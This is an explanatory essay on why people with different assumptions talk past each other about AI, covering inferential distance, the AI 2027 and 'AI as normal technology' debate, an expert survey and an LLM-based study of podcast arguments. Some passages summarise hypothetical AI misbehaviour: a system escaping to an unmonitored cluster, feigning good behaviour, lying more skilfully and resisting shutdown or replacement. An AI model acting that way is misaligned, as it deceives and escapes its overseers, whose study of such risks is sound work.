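# Why people with different assumptions about AI talk past each other, and what has been tried to fix it

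## Inferential distance and the main views about AI

People who argue about artificial intelligence (AI) often start from different assumptions about what AI is, how fast a technology can change the world and what counts as evidence, so one side may see gaps in an argument that the other considers complete. People often call this problem inferential distance, though the term fits some cases better than others. It refers to the number of concepts and steps a listener still lacks before a claim can make sense to them.

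Two texts from April 2025 provide an example. In *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) described a dated scenario in which AI systems overtake humans at every task during 2027. Two weeks later, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, published *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) with the Knight First Amendment Institute. They compared AI to electricity and expected its effects to take decades. The two groups have talked often since then. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) write that the AI 2027 team keeps asking them what the world will look like in 2027. They answer, "Pretty much like the world in 2025." The team then asks about 2035 or 2045 and, according to Narayanan and Kapoor, sees their lack of a scenario as a defect in their thinking. They reply that writing scenarios for particular years only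 makes sense to people who already hold the other side's assumptions.

In *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* (2025), a joint statement in the magazine Asterisk, both groups said that the world of early 2029 would probably still look basically as it did in 2025, though the AI 2027 team only barely agreed. They disagreed about whether someone who makes claims about AI's future should have to describe what 2035 will look like.

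### What inferential distance means

The term "inferential distance" comes from *Expecting Short Inferential Distances*, a 2007 blog post about explaining science by Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the best-known people warning that AI could kill everyone. In his example, a biologist defends evolution as the simplest explanation. A physicist accepts that as a strong argument, because physicists learn a history, from Newton to Einstein, in which simplicity counts for a great deal. Someone without that training hears a mildly interesting remark. Simplicity doesn't help them much with office politics or a broken car, so they don't see why it should settle where species came from. The listener decides that the biologist is arrogant and too attached to an idea, and the biologist decides that the listener is an idiot. Neither notices that the biologist hasn't explained why scientists trust simple theories.

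Yudkowsky's remedy is to start from what the audience already knows or accepts and to lay out every step from there. He observes that explainers usually go back one step when they need to go back two or more. Hinting that the audience is a dozen steps behind does not help, because it just sounds condescending.

Yudkowsky also offers a reason why people underestimate the distance. Early humans lived in bands of at most 200 people, without writing, and everyone in a band had the same background knowledge. Someone who found an oasis had to explain where it was, but everyone already knew what an oasis was. On this account, people still expect every listener to be one inferential step away. This is a conjecture, and Yudkowsky cites no experiment for it. He says only that, together with two biases, "I think this explains a lot". The biases are the illusion of transparency (people overrate how clearly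 their meaning comes across) and the habit of modeling other minds on one's own. Either bias could produce the mistake on its own, so his advice about steps does not depend on the evolutionary explanation.

### Three different gaps

In Yudkowsky's example, the biologist is right and the listener lacks only a piece of background knowledge. The example is hard to apply to arguments about AI because each side thinks it is in the biologist's position. The phrase "inferential gap" lumps together at least three situations, and Yudkowsky's remedy was designed for only one of them.

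Sometimes a listener shares an argument's premises, meaning the claims it relies on, stated or not, but lacks some of its steps. For example, the worry that a company might not know what goals its own AI system has sounds absurd to somebody who thinks engineers write the system line by line, because they could just read the code. Kokotajlo and colleagues supply the missing step in a box beside the story in *AI 2027*. Developers train a large neural network on data instead of programming its behavior. They can write down rules and train the system to follow them, but they have to judge from its behavior whether the training worked. A listener who knows this can see why people worry, even if he doesn't share the worry.

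In other cases, both people know every step of the argument, but one rejects a premise. Kokotajlo and colleagues expect very fast progress from recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research that produces better AI systems. Narayanan and Kapoor understand the idea but think it would not lead to superintelligence, because the obstacles to building and deploying powerful AI lie outside the system, where a better design cannot remove them. Explaining recursive self-improvement to them again would not change their minds, but evidence about the obstacles might.

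People can also disagree about which kinds of argument deserve belief. *Why They Disagree* (2025), which breaks public arguments about AI risk into single premises, contrasts Yudkowsky with the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen, who complains that the case for existential risk has no testable content. Yudkowsky describes a scenario in which developers train AI systems on internet-connected computers whose security has human and technical weaknesses. A clever enough system could exploit one to reach a less controlled computing cluster and improve itself there, unobserved, until it was smart enough to kill everyone. *Why They Disagree* counts this scenario as testable and classifies the disagreement as factual, but it seems to be at least partly about standards of evidence. Andreessen also considers the extinction claim extraordinary, and a person who wants extraordinary evidence is unlikely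 to accept even a detailed, plausible story as a test.

Values can divide people in the same way. Two people may give the same odds to an AI catastrophe in 2040 and still disagree over whether preventing it should take money and attention away from helping job applicants whom a biased hiring system turns down today.

Explaining more helps only when the listener is missing steps in the argument. When premises, standards or values differ, a speaker who keeps explaining will probably just come to think the listener is slow. A lack of technical knowledge does not seem to be the main problem in the AI dispute. *Making AI Inevitable* (2025), which compares two camps' assumptions about AI's future, attributes their disagreement much more to heuristics, metaphors and "folk theories" than to technical knowledge. That conclusion comes from interpreting texts, not from measurement, but the exchange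 about 2027 fits it, since neither group lacked technical background. Kokotajlo and colleagues write scenarios on principle, because claims about the future are often vague and a concrete prediction lets people check years later who was right. Narayanan and Kapoor compare themselves to someone at the start of the Industrial Revolution, who could usefully have thought about an industrial world but could not have predicted electricity or computers.

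### Basic terms

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) has so many meanings that the two groups had to agree on one before they could write together. They define strong AGI as AI that can do virtually everything top humans can do, including learning and acting on its own, but faster and more cheaply. Superintelligence means AI that far surpasses humans in nearly everything. Narayanan and Kapoor consider the usual concept of superintelligence incoherent, so anyone who uses the word with them is already assuming something they reject.

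Alignment is the task of getting an AI system to pursue what its makers or users intend. A misaligned system follows its design or instructions, but these fail to capture what people wanted. In misuse, a person intends harm. Control means limiting what a system can do, whatever it is pursuing, for example by monitoring it or restricting its access to other systems. An existential catastrophe is human extinction or a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects, so a terrible war from which humanity could recover would not count.

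Kokotajlo and colleagues use a number called the progress multiplier to describe recursive self-improvement. A multiplier of 1.5 means that a company makes as much research progress in a week with AI help as it would in a week and a half without it. The multiplier measures relative speed and does not remove limits on progress. If the cost of training a model of a given ability halves every year with human researchers alone, it would halve every 3.65 days with a multiplier of 100. But if human research would have hit diminishing returns and physical limits after five to ten years, the faster research would hit them after 18.25 to 36.5 days.

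Diffusion is the spread of a technology through firms, institutions and daily life after its invention. Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish it from adoption, a single person's or firm's decision to use the technology. They cite a study that found that 40% of US adults used generative AI in August 2024. Because most used it infrequently, their use made up only 0.5% to 3.5% of work hours.

A base rate is how often similar events have happened before, which gives a starting estimate. Forecasters can disagree about which events are similar. Narayanan and Kapoor start from electricity, computers and the internet, all of which took decades to change the economy. Kokotajlo and colleagues compare predicting the course of superhuman AI to predicting a third world war, but say that superhuman AI departs even further from past cases. For the years up to 2026, they mostly extend trends in computing power,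 algorithms and benchmark scores.

### Four views

The journalist Derek Thompson argues in *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate* (2026) that the most urgent disputes about AI policy depend on whether AI is normal. That question separates two of the main views, while two others are compatible with either answer.

People who hold the superintelligence view think AI is likely to surpass humans in nearly everything, perhaps within years, and may escape human control. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) records that many of them believe switching on a superintelligent system before anyone has solved alignment would be irreversible. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's reason is that an unfriendly superintelligence would stop people from replacing it or changing its preferences. These writers do not claim to know in detail what would happen next, but they tend to expect that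 humans would not survive.

*AI 2027* is a dated scenario in which a fictional company, OpenBrain, builds AI systems that are good at AI research and uses each one to develop the next. Early in 2026, AI help makes OpenBrain's algorithmic progress 50% faster, and a year later three times as fast. In March 2027 the company runs 200,000 copies of a system that codes better than any human, but bottlenecks elsewhere in the research limit the overall speed-up to a factor of four. As training goes on, its researchers catch the system lying less often, but they cannot tell whether it has become more honest or better at lying. Kokotajlo and colleagues wrote two endings, a "race" and a "slowdown", and say they were aiming for accuracy and recommending neither. The year in the title was their single most likely one, not their median. Three of the team gave median dates for strong AGI of 2028 to 2031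 when they published, and of 2030 to 2035 later that year.

On the normal-technology view, AI is a powerful general-purpose technology whose effects arrive gradually and stay under human control. "We're not AI skeptics," Narayanan told the political scientist Yascha Mounk in *Arvind Narayanan on Why AI Isn't All That Revolutionary*. He and Kapoor argue that many steps separate a better AI method from any effect on society. Somebody has to turn the method into a product, people have to learn to use it, and organizations and laws often have to change around it. Each step limits how quickly the effects can arrive. Electric dynamos barely raised measured productivity for nearly 40 years after Edison's first central generating station, until factory owners redesigned their buildings around production lines. AlphaZero, a game-playing program, learned chess in a few hours by playing against itself.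 Self-driving cars improve through a similar feedback loop, but the process took more than two decades because errors on the road are dangerous.

Narayanan and Kapoor make a largely separate argument about safety. They argue that power, the ability to change one's environment, is what matters, and that organizations do not give a system consequential decisions until it has proved reliable in smaller ones. A system that took its orders too literally would fail those earlier trials. A system might also feign good behavior until it had gained enough power. People on the superintelligence side regard this possibility as a time bomb, while Narayanan and Kapoor regard it as an important engineering problem. They concede that their whole thesis is more likely to be wrong if recursive self-improvement arrives. Narayanan's *What will be left for us to work on?* still defended the framework in July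 2026, "unless and until" such a discontinuity occurs.

People who hold the controllable-AI view also expect very capable AI, even AI smarter than humans, but they think engineers will build it step by step and design it to be safe. Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner who was for years Meta's chief AI scientist, argued for this view in the 2023 Munk Debate, a public debate in Toronto about whether AI is an existential threat. He thinks that intelligence does not bring a wish to dominate, and that a machine will pursue the objectives its designers build in. He often compares the work to the development of jet engines, which engineers made reliable through long refinement. Narayanan and Kapoor's optimism relies on the claim that AI will not be meaningfully more capable than people who work with AI. LeCun's relies instead on early systems being weak enough for people to correct their mistakes.

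People who hold the present-harms view think that the harms AI does now deserve priority over speculative catastrophe. The best known include the computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the linguist Emily Bender, who co-wrote a widely read 2021 paper on the dangers of large language models. When an open letter called in March 2023 for a pause in training the most powerful systems, they and two co-authors objected that it focused on hypothetical risks and ignored the exploitation of workers, the taking of data and the concentration of power. An article from the technology publisher O'Reilly similarly contrasts real harms, from problems such as bias and poor data, with "apocalyptic" ones that belong to science fiction. Its author worries most about scale, because employers used to reject qualified women and minority applicants one at a time, with a person carrying out each decision, whereas software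 can reject them in bulk.

One person can hold parts of several of these positions. Narayanan and Kapoor's earlier project, AI Snake Oil, was about dubious and harmful applications already in use. They still maintain that, if AI is normal technology, harms such as inequality and mass surveillance matter far more than the catastrophic risks. They therefore start from the premise of the normal-technology view and reach the conclusion of the present-harms view. A person can also fear both superintelligence and biased hiring software without contradiction, though anyone with a single budget for both will have to rank them. Narayanan and Kapoor think a reader can coherently accept their economic argument without their safety argument, but they warn that a blend of their essay with *AI 2027* may contradict itself because the two rest on such different accounts of how technology affects society.

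How friendly someone is toward the AI industry is a poor guide to their views about AI. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) place people on a chart by how seriously they take AI's power to transform society and how seriously they take the bottlenecks in its way. Many heads of AI companies share a corner with some of the industry's strongest critics, because both groups think AI capability decides the outcome. Kapoor and his coauthors call this corner technological determinism, though few people in it would describe themselves that way.

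## Unfamiliar concepts and unstated premises

People who explain something tend to leave out the parts they know best. In 1989 the economists Colin Camerer, George Loewenstein and Martin Weber named this tendency the curse of knowledge. Academy 4SC's *Curse of Knowledge* defines it as unknowingly assuming that listeners have the background to follow what is being said.

The best-known demonstration is Elizabeth Newton's 1990 doctoral study in psychology at Stanford, *The Rocky Road from Actions to Intentions*. Newton gave people a list of 25 familiar songs. Each person chose a song and tapped its rhythm on a table while a listener tried to name it. The tappers predicted that listeners would name half of the songs correctly. According to Temple Law's *Brain Lessons*, listeners named three out of 120, or 2.5%. The tappers heard the melody in their heads as they tapped, and apparently they could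 not imagine hearing only the taps.

The gap is so wide partly because a tapped rhythm conveys little of a song, and the tappers could not hum or answer questions, as someone explaining an idea can. Other researchers often cite the experiment, but it remains unpublished outside the dissertation. Published work has found a similar pattern. In the five experiments of *Egocentrism over e-mail* (2005), people tended to overestimate how well they communicated by e-mail, and the last two experiments suggested that they had trouble setting aside their own perspective.

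Listeners can overestimate how much they have understood, too. Language Log's *Illusions of understanding* reports an experiment in which Chinese listeners tried to work out what Chinese speakers meant by a set of phrases. The speakers thought they had been understood 70% of the time, and the listeners thought they had understood 85% of the time. The listeners were actually right 44% of the time, compared with the 25% expected from guessing. If both people believe the listener has understood, neither has a reason to go over the message again.

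The linguist Steven Pinker blames the curse of knowledge for a good deal of unclear academic prose. The Association for Psychological Science's *The Curse of Knowledge* sums up his point as "The more you know, the less clearly you write." The problem can easily arise in writing about AI risk. Someone who has worked on alignment for years may write that an advanced system would resist being switched off, without giving the argument behind the claim. The unstated argument, called instrumental convergence, is that agents with very different goals will tend to pursue some of the same sub-goals, such as staying in operation, because a system can't achieve anything once it is switched off. A reader who has never met this idea may think the writer is predicting a machine that becomes conscious and fears death, and may not realize that this is a misunderstanding.

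### What AI experts know about AI safety

In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), Severin Field tried to find out how much of the disagreement among experts comes from gaps of this kind. "P(doom)" is slang for a person's estimate of the chance of an AI catastrophe. Field e-mailed a survey to 1,090 people, most of whom had written papers for NeurIPS, a large machine learning conference, and 111 (about 10%) responded. Two thirds of the respondents were academics and a sixth worked in industry. Safety researchers made up 9%, and most of them came from the fellowship program that funded the survey.

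The participants rated how well they knew four terms from machine learning and four from AI safety, on a scale from "never heard of it" to "know it well". The safety terms were instrumental convergence, the alignment problem, scalable oversight and coherent extrapolated volition. Scalable oversight refers to methods for supervising and evaluating AI systems as they become more capable than humans. Coherent extrapolated volition is a proposal that AI should pursue what people would want if they were wiser and better informed and had more time to reflect. Participants also rated their agreement with nine statements that Field had drawn from 42 earlier interviews with AI experts.

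Some answers tended to go together, and Field groups them into two outlooks. People who see AI as a controllable tool are likely to agree that future AIs will have no goals of their own, that warnings of catastrophe are overstated and that "we can always just turn off our AIs if they behave badly". They also want AGI sooner. People who see AI as an uncontrollable agent expect advanced systems to spontaneously develop drives toward self-preservation and control, and think technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks.

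These outlooks are patterns in the answers, and many participants did not fit neatly into either. In the whole sample, 77% agreed that researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks and 43% agreed that such risks are generally overstated, so at least a fifth agreed with both statements. A person can, without contradiction, think a danger deserves attention and find the public warnings exaggerated.

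Many participants did not know the safety vocabulary. For instrumental convergence, 63% had never heard of the term or had only heard of it. The share was 58% for scalable oversight and 33% for the alignment problem. Field's abstract and results section describe one figure differently. According to the abstract, only 21% of the experts "had heard of" instrumental convergence, but in the results section 21% is the share who knew it well or fairly well. The results section must be right, because if 79% had never heard of the term, the share who had never heard or only heard of it would be at least 79%, not 63%.

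People who knew AI safety terms were less likely to see AI as a tool. Among those familiar with scalable oversight, 15% agreed that we can always turn AI systems off, compared with 41% of those unfamiliar with it. Among those familiar with instrumental convergence, 29% expected future AIs to be tools without goals, compared with 41% of those unfamiliar with it. Knowing instrumental convergence was only weakly correlated (−0.23) with believing that catastrophic risks are overstated, and accounts for about 5% of the variation in that belief.

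### Whether unfamiliarity explains skepticism

Field infers that some skepticism about AI safety may come more from not knowing the research than from rejecting its premises. If so, most of the dispute would come from unfamiliarity, and a good explanation would resolve much of it. The survey gives this idea only limited support.

The causation could run the other way, because people who already worry about AI have more reason to read about AI safety. Safety researchers, for example, know the vocabulary because their job requires it, and many of them presumably took the job because they were worried. On a scale from 1 to 5, their average agreement that we can always turn AI systems off was 1.29, compared with 2.93 for the academics. There may have been only seven safety researchers, since every average reported for them is a multiple of one seventh. In a sample of 111, a handful of people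 with extreme answers can produce much of a weak correlation.

Self-selection makes the result even harder to interpret. Nine out of ten people who received the e-mail did not answer it, and Field acknowledges that experts interested in AI safety may have been more willing to respond than skeptics. The survey splits the sample by profession, but this doesn't solve the problem, because the academics who answered may differ from those who didn't.

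People can also understand an idea without knowing the term for it. In the same survey, 43% of participants had never heard of empirical risk minimization or had only heard of it. The term means choosing the model with the smallest average error on the training data, which many of them probably do at work without using the name. Something similar seems true of instrumental convergence, since 51% of participants expected advanced systems to develop self-preservation drives, far more than knew the term well.

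Field also ran an experiment that tests the idea more directly. Between two rounds of rating the statements, each participant read a short passage, which the survey software picked at random from four:

- an excerpt on alignment by Stuart Russell, a leading AI researcher and textbook author
- Bill Joy's "Why the Future Doesn't Need Us", a warning about technology that deals mostly with fields other than AI
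- a vivid scenario of the near future by Leopold Aschenbrenner
- a WIRED news story about preventing malicious use of AI, which mentioned neither AGI nor existential risk and served as the comparison

Participants found Russell's passage the most convincing. Their answers moved slightly toward concern after the reading, but the change was not statistically significant. Aschenbrenner's scenario and the news story drew similar reactions. Field suggests that people may have been defensive or may find it hard to update a whole worldview at once.

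The null result doesn't show that explaining is useless, because the experiment could easily have missed a modest effect. Only 87 participants reached the last part of the survey, about 22 for each passage, and the reading took less than five minutes. Still, if skeptics disagreed only because they hadn't heard the argument, a passage by Russell should probably have changed their views more than a news story did. Some participants followed the argument but rejected its grounds. One complained that the passage extrapolated naively from a set of data points, and another saw dramatic storytelling and no evidence.

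The survey mostly measures gaps in knowledge on one side of the debate. It does include machine learning terms, and safety researchers knew the harder ones slightly less well than other participants did. But it has no questions about the economic history behind the normal-technology view, such as how factories took decades to make good use of electricity. A survey with such questions might show that some of the people most familiar with instrumental convergence lack the background to follow the normal-technology view.

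### How to find premises that nobody stated

A questionnaire can only cover premises its designer has already thought of. Özgecan Koçak, Phanish Puranam and Nghi Truong, who work at business schools, wanted a way to find the premises in what people had said of their own accord, including premises they never stated. In *Why They Disagree*, they applied their method to episodes of the Lex Fridman podcast from April 2018 to March 2026. The interviews often last two or three hours, and the guests include many of the best-known people in AI.

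They treat an opinion as the conclusion of a chain of premises and sort the premises into five types. The table's last column shows how often guests left each type unstated.

| Type of premise | What it claims | Example from the interviews | Left unstated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factual | Something is or was the case | Formal verification of software never reaches complete certainty | 9.1% |
| Forecast | Something will happen | Superintelligence will emerge gradually | 4.9% |
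| Causal | One thing brings about, changes or prevents another | A personal AI assistant will block manipulative messages as a spam filter does | 32.3% |
| Definitional | A term covers certain things | True connection requires being deeply seen and understood | 39.7% |
| Evaluative | Something is good or bad | Replacing human contact with AI contact is undesirable | 42.5% |

Language models do nearly all of the reading, first reducing each interview to a summary of what the guest said about AI's risks and effects on people. Working separately from that summary, DeepSeek and Claude each list the guest's conclusions and the premises behind them, label every premise by type, and record which premises work together and which lead to the next step. GPT-4.1 compares the two versions with the summary and produces a final version. An ordinary program then checks whether each chain of premises and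 conclusions is properly formed and sends faulty ones back for repair.

The models recover a guest's unstated premises by treating the argument as intended to be coherent and adding whatever it needs. For example, when Marc Andreessen demanded extraordinary proof, the models added the premise that it is extraordinary to claim AI could destroy humanity. Without that premise, his demand would have nothing to do with AI. Eliezer Yudkowsky would probably dispute the premise, so a reply that attacked the demand itself would miss the disagreement.

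Of the 1,943 conclusions about AI that the models extracted, 76% rested on at least one unstated premise. Guests stated almost all of their facts and forecasts, but were much less likely to say what they valued or how they were using a word. The researchers suspect that these premises seemed too obvious to the guests to mention. That would be the tapper's mistake again, but a transcript can't show why someone left something out. The guest may have been tactful, or short of time, or may never have thought about it.

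Assuming coherence carries some risk. The models will build a coherent argument even for a guest who didn't have one, and another reader might complete the same argument with a different premise. As a check, two doctoral students made their own chains from 30 of the summaries, then examined the 200 chains the models had made from the same summaries. They found nothing invented and accepted 196 without reservation. But they worked from model-written summaries, so the check would not catch anything the summaries had lost or distorted.

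### LeCun and Yampolskiy

To compare people who disagree about a topic, the same models pair every optimistic conclusion with every pessimistic one, whether or not the two guests ever met. They check whether one person could hold both conclusions and, if so, drop the pair. In the remaining pairs they look for divergences, which are points where the two chains contain incompatible claims about the same thing. A divergence is a root if it doesn't depend on any other. To identify roots, the models check whether one divergence would disappear if the two guests settled another.

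*Why They Disagree* uses the disagreement between Yann LeCun and Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who writes about AI safety, as a worked example. Field cites Yampolskiy's estimate of a 99% chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe and describes LeCun's as effectively zero.

LeCun concludes in his interview that people overstate the catastrophic risks of AI and that gradual development will keep them manageable. He expects superintelligence to come through a series of slightly smarter systems, starting with a machine as smart as a cat, and thinks engineers can add safeguards at each stage. Many developers will be building AI at the same time, he says, so if some systems go rogue, people can use good ones against them. He also says that past breakthroughs have always led to countermeasures, and he sees no reason why AI should be different.

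Yampolskiy concludes that nobody can guarantee control over superintelligence in the long run, and he compares the task to building a perpetual motion machine. A permanent guarantee would require the most complex software ever written to stay free of bugs for a hundred years or more. The models add the premise he leaves out, that nobody has ever managed this with complex software. Formal verification, which mathematically proves that software behaves as specified, can approach certainty but not reach it. A system that modifies itself could also store parts of its code somewhere no proof would cover. If a mistake caused an existential catastrophe, nobody would get a chance to correct it.

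In the models, the two men disagree on seven points, and three of these are the roots of the others. The first is a forecast about whether AI will improve slowly enough for safety measures to keep up. The second is a causal question about whether a large population of good AI systems could make a rogue system's damage recoverable. The third is a factual question about whether the history of countermeasures is evidence about a risk that allows no second attempt. The other four disputes concern safeguards added step by step, built-in rules of obedience, whether better systems are automatically safer, and whether AI resembles a jet engine or a perpetual motion machine. In the models, all four would be resolved if the two men agreed on the forecast.

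That is much easier to work with than two long interviews, but parts of the analysis are open to question. Even if Yampolskiy conceded that AI will improve slowly, he could still say that no proof about self-modifying software is ever complete, so the dispute over safeguards would probably continue. The models also did not always agree on which divergences were roots. In the debate on existential risk, the two models working separately both matched the final decision for 72.5% of the divergences.

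The two conclusions also use different standards for safety. LeCun claims that the risk is manageable, while Yampolskiy claims that permanent safety is impossible to guarantee. A person could accept both claims, just as people fly even though nobody can guarantee that a plane will never crash. The researchers say the disagreement is not about values because both men regard extinction as unacceptable. But people who agree on that can still disagree, partly because of their values, about how small the chance of extinction must be before a company may go ahead.

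### Where the arguments part

The researchers made the same comparison for debates about existential risk, employment, and AI's effect on human relationships. The baseline for each type of premise is its share of all premises. If people were equally likely to disagree about anything they said, a type that made up 30% of the premises would also make up about 30% of the divergences. This table gives the baseline in parentheses after each figure.

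| Type of root divergence | Existential risk | Employment | Relationships |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factual | 19.0% (38.6%) | 7.5% (33.8%) | 6.9% (34.2%) |
| Forecast | 25.7% (10.7%) | 47.8% (18.9%) | 10.7% (12.1%) |
| Causal | 40.1% (28.6%) | 37.8% (29.0%) | 42.3% (24.0%) |
| Definitional | 4.0% (5.5%) | 0.2% (2.5%) | 10.4% (4.1%) |
| Evaluative | 11.1% (16.6%) | 6.7% (15.8%) | 29.6% (25.6%) |

Guests talk about facts more than anything else, but they seldom disagree about them. In the existential-risk debate, about two thirds of the roots of disagreement are causal claims or forecasts. Value disputes are rarer than the number of value premises would suggest, and a months-long adversarial collaboration among forecasters also found little moral conflict. In the employment debate, nearly half of the roots are forecasts, because so much depends on whether new jobs will replace the lost ones as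 they have in the past. Some pairs disagree about more than forecasts. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, and the investor Ray Dalio both expect automation to displace workers. They differ on whether the gains will spread and whether displaced workers will recover without government help, and also on whether a change that benefits people on average can still be an emergency for the people it harms.

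In the debate about relationships, by contrast, the models classify every divergence between the two sides as evaluative. Eugenia Kuyda, founder of the AI companion app Replika, argues that AI companions can reduce loneliness, and she reports that 80% of conversations make users feel better. The neuroscientist Andrew Huberman worries about AI personas on dating platforms because he values real human interaction more. If the models are right, more data about users' moods would not settle the disagreement, because Huberman doubts that a good feeling from an artificial partner is what people need. However, nobody asked Huberman about Kuyda's figures, and none of the three premises in his chain mentions them, so he may doubt the 80% as well.

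This contrast rests on only 36 optimistic and 29 pessimistic conclusions about relationships. The extra disputes over values and definitions are not statistically significant, so the difference from the other debates is plausible but needs testing on a larger sample. A clearer difference is that only 26% of the optimist–pessimist pairs on relationships contradicted each other at all, compared with 82% on existential risk. An optimist who says that AI companions comfort isolated people and a pessimist who says that companies will exploit users' trust can both be right, because they are making claims about different things.

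The method may also miss some conflicts of values because it is designed to compare people within a topic and discard differences of emphasis, while people with the present-harms view often object to the choice of topic. In one pair from the study, the AI researcher Andrew Ng says that talk about AGI alignment distracts from immediate problems such as job displacement, and the economist Paul Krugman says that automation is no greater a threat than past changes. The models judged the two conclusions incompatible but could not find a premise on which the two men disagreed, because Krugman was arguing about the scale of job losses and Ng about which problems deserve attention. The researchers also acknowledge that the five types do not include a separate one for disputes about what counts as good evidence. When the models invented labels such as "epistemic" for some of these disputes, the researchers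 mostly reclassified the disputes as evaluative.

Podcast guests are also an unusual group, mostly prominent people with a case to make. The reasons they give on air may not be the ones that convinced them. The host tends to steer toward science and technology, which may bring out causal arguments more than moral ones. The pairing can also put a remark from 2018 next to one from 2026, and some of the disagreement may then come from what happened in between.

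### A different repair for each type

Even roughly identifying the type of disagreement is useful, because different types call for different responses. When people disagree about a current fact, somebody can look it up or collect the data. A forecast usually can't be settled that way, but both sides can say what they expect to see and revise their views as the evidence comes in. Causal claims call for research and for tests on which the two sides predict different results. For instance, researchers could use weak systems in a closed environment to at least begin studying whether good AI systems can contain a rogue one, although Yampolskiy could fairly object that success there would prove little about superintelligence.

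Disputes over definitions need translation, where each person says what they mean without using the disputed word. The *AI 2027* and normal-technology groups did this when they agreed on a description of strong AGI. For disputes over values, *Why They Disagree* suggests negotiation and reframing, which means presenting a proposal in terms of moral concerns the other side already has.

A writer who can spell out only part of an argument should probably start with the causal steps. Guests left about a third of these steps unstated, and in all three debates people disagreed about them more often than the baseline would predict. Values and definitions went unstated even more often, but outside the debate on relationships they were less often the source of a dispute. Some writers number all their premises, so readers can say exactly which one they reject.

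## How assumptions, vocabulary and standards of evidence reinforce one another

Numbering the premises of an argument works best if a reader can give up one premise and keep the others. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that people can do this with their views about AI. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, they write that a worldview consists of assumptions, vocabulary, interpretations of evidence, tools for gaining knowledge, predictions and possibly values. They say these parts reinforce each other and form "a tight bundle".

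Narayanan and Kapoor assume that the main limits on AI's effects lie outside the technology, so they talk about power and diffusion and avoid the word "intelligence". Someone who thinks in those terms will look first at how many hours people spend using AI, and only then at its test scores. The hours they cite are low, which supports their prediction of gradual change and seems to confirm their assumption. People who hold the superintelligence view assume that a system's capability determines what happens, so they measure capability with benchmarks, extend the trend and write a scenario about where it leads. Rising scores seem to confirm their assumption too. Narayanan and Kapoor admit that their thesis strikes many readers as almost tautological, and add that two contradictory worldviews can each seem that way to the people who hold them.

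A statement based on one bundle of assumptions, vocabulary and standards of evidence can therefore look foolish to someone who interprets it using the other. Narayanan and Kapoor's main example is a reply to their essay, written by Scott Alexander, a doctor and blogger who co-wrote *AI 2027*. The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* disputes six of their claims. They thought Alexander had written this reply in good faith but mostly talked past them. They declined to answer point by point because they expected to talk past him in turn, and said they would rather have a moderated conversation. On three of the topics, the misreadings can be separated from the real disagreements.

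### Recursive self-improvement

In 2025 Alexander and his colleagues expected AI to enter a loop of self-improvement within two to ten years. They thought that by the end of it, AI systems would be able to do whatever Narayanan and Kapoor had calculated they could not. They called this the key point of disagreement and complained that Narayanan and Kapoor's essay treated it as a side issue. Narayanan and Kapoor replied that they barely discussed it because they think the main obstacles lie outside the AI system.

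Their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute did give some reasons to doubt that AI research itself will speed up so much. AI researchers tend to crowd around popular ideas, and they neglected neural networks for decades. An analysis of more than a billion citations in 241 subjects found that new ideas catch on less easily in fields that publish more papers. Further progress may also require experiments on people and organizations, which society probably won't let AI developers scale up quickly. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore expected automation to take over AI research gradually, without a single moment when self-improvement begins.

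Alexander and his colleagues agree that there will be no single moment, but reply that continuous change, such as exponential growth, can still be dangerously steep. They also argue that a system that learns more from each example needs fewer experiments. Teenagers learn to drive in a few months, while self-driving cars have taken two decades, and they see no reason why AI must always learn so inefficiently.

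From Narayanan and Kapoor's perspective, most of this misses the point, because they had written that their argument holds even if AI methods improve arbitrarily fast. The reply quotes that sentence but answers it elsewhere, in a passage about who will adopt AI. There the team says companies with superintelligence could use it to overcome other bottlenecks, for instance by influencing bureaucracies to cut red tape.

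The underlying disagreement is about whether a capable enough system can overcome the obstacles outside it. Narayanan and Kapoor mention air traffic control, which still runs on mid-20th-century technology even though the drawbacks of the delay are obvious. Better designs don't help much when the difficulty is getting institutions to change. Alexander's side would presumably answer that a sufficiently persuasive planner could get them to change, which is one reason the two groups care so much about whether AI can be superhumanly persuasive.

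Narayanan and Kapoor also go too far when they say self-improvement is not a crux for them. They concede that it would make their thesis more likely to be wrong, so it must be at least part of one.

### How fast AI is spreading

Narayanan and Kapoor based their claim about slow diffusion in part on about 50 applications that predict how individuals will behave or fare, such as tools that estimate a person's risk of committing a crime. Most still use decades-old statistical techniques, partly because complex models fail in ways that are hard to foresee. For example, the health software company Epic built a sepsis prediction tool that did well in the company's own tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. One of the tool's inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis.

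Alexander and his colleagues think these examples come from the most conservative users, while the most aggressive users determine how quickly AI is adopted. They cite a study in which 76% of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decisions and another in which AI use among legal professionals rose from 19% to 79% in a year. Much of this happened without any institution's approval. They also point out that Grok, the chatbot built into the social network X, called itself "MechaHitler" after an untested update, and millions of people kept asking it factual questions.

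Narayanan and Kapoor reply that releasing a product to millions of people is not diffusion. Almost a year after ChatGPT got its "thinking" models, which reason at length before answering, less than 1% of users turned to them on any given day. They agree that most doctors now use AI, but note that the survey behind this claim counts doctors who use it to transcribe dictated notes. About 12% of doctors asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, up from 11% the year before.

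The two sides seem to have similar views of how doctors use AI. Alexander says that he and a growing number of his colleagues type in a treatment plan and ask the AI whether there are any red flags. Narayanan and Kapoor consider this sensible, since even an unreliable system can be good at catching errors. But he takes it as evidence that doctors adopted AI without waiting for hospitals to approve it, while they take it as evidence that doctors are being careful and keeping the decision for themselves. Even the figures of 76% and 12% may not conflict, because "clinical decisions" probably covers much more than second opinions on a diagnosis.

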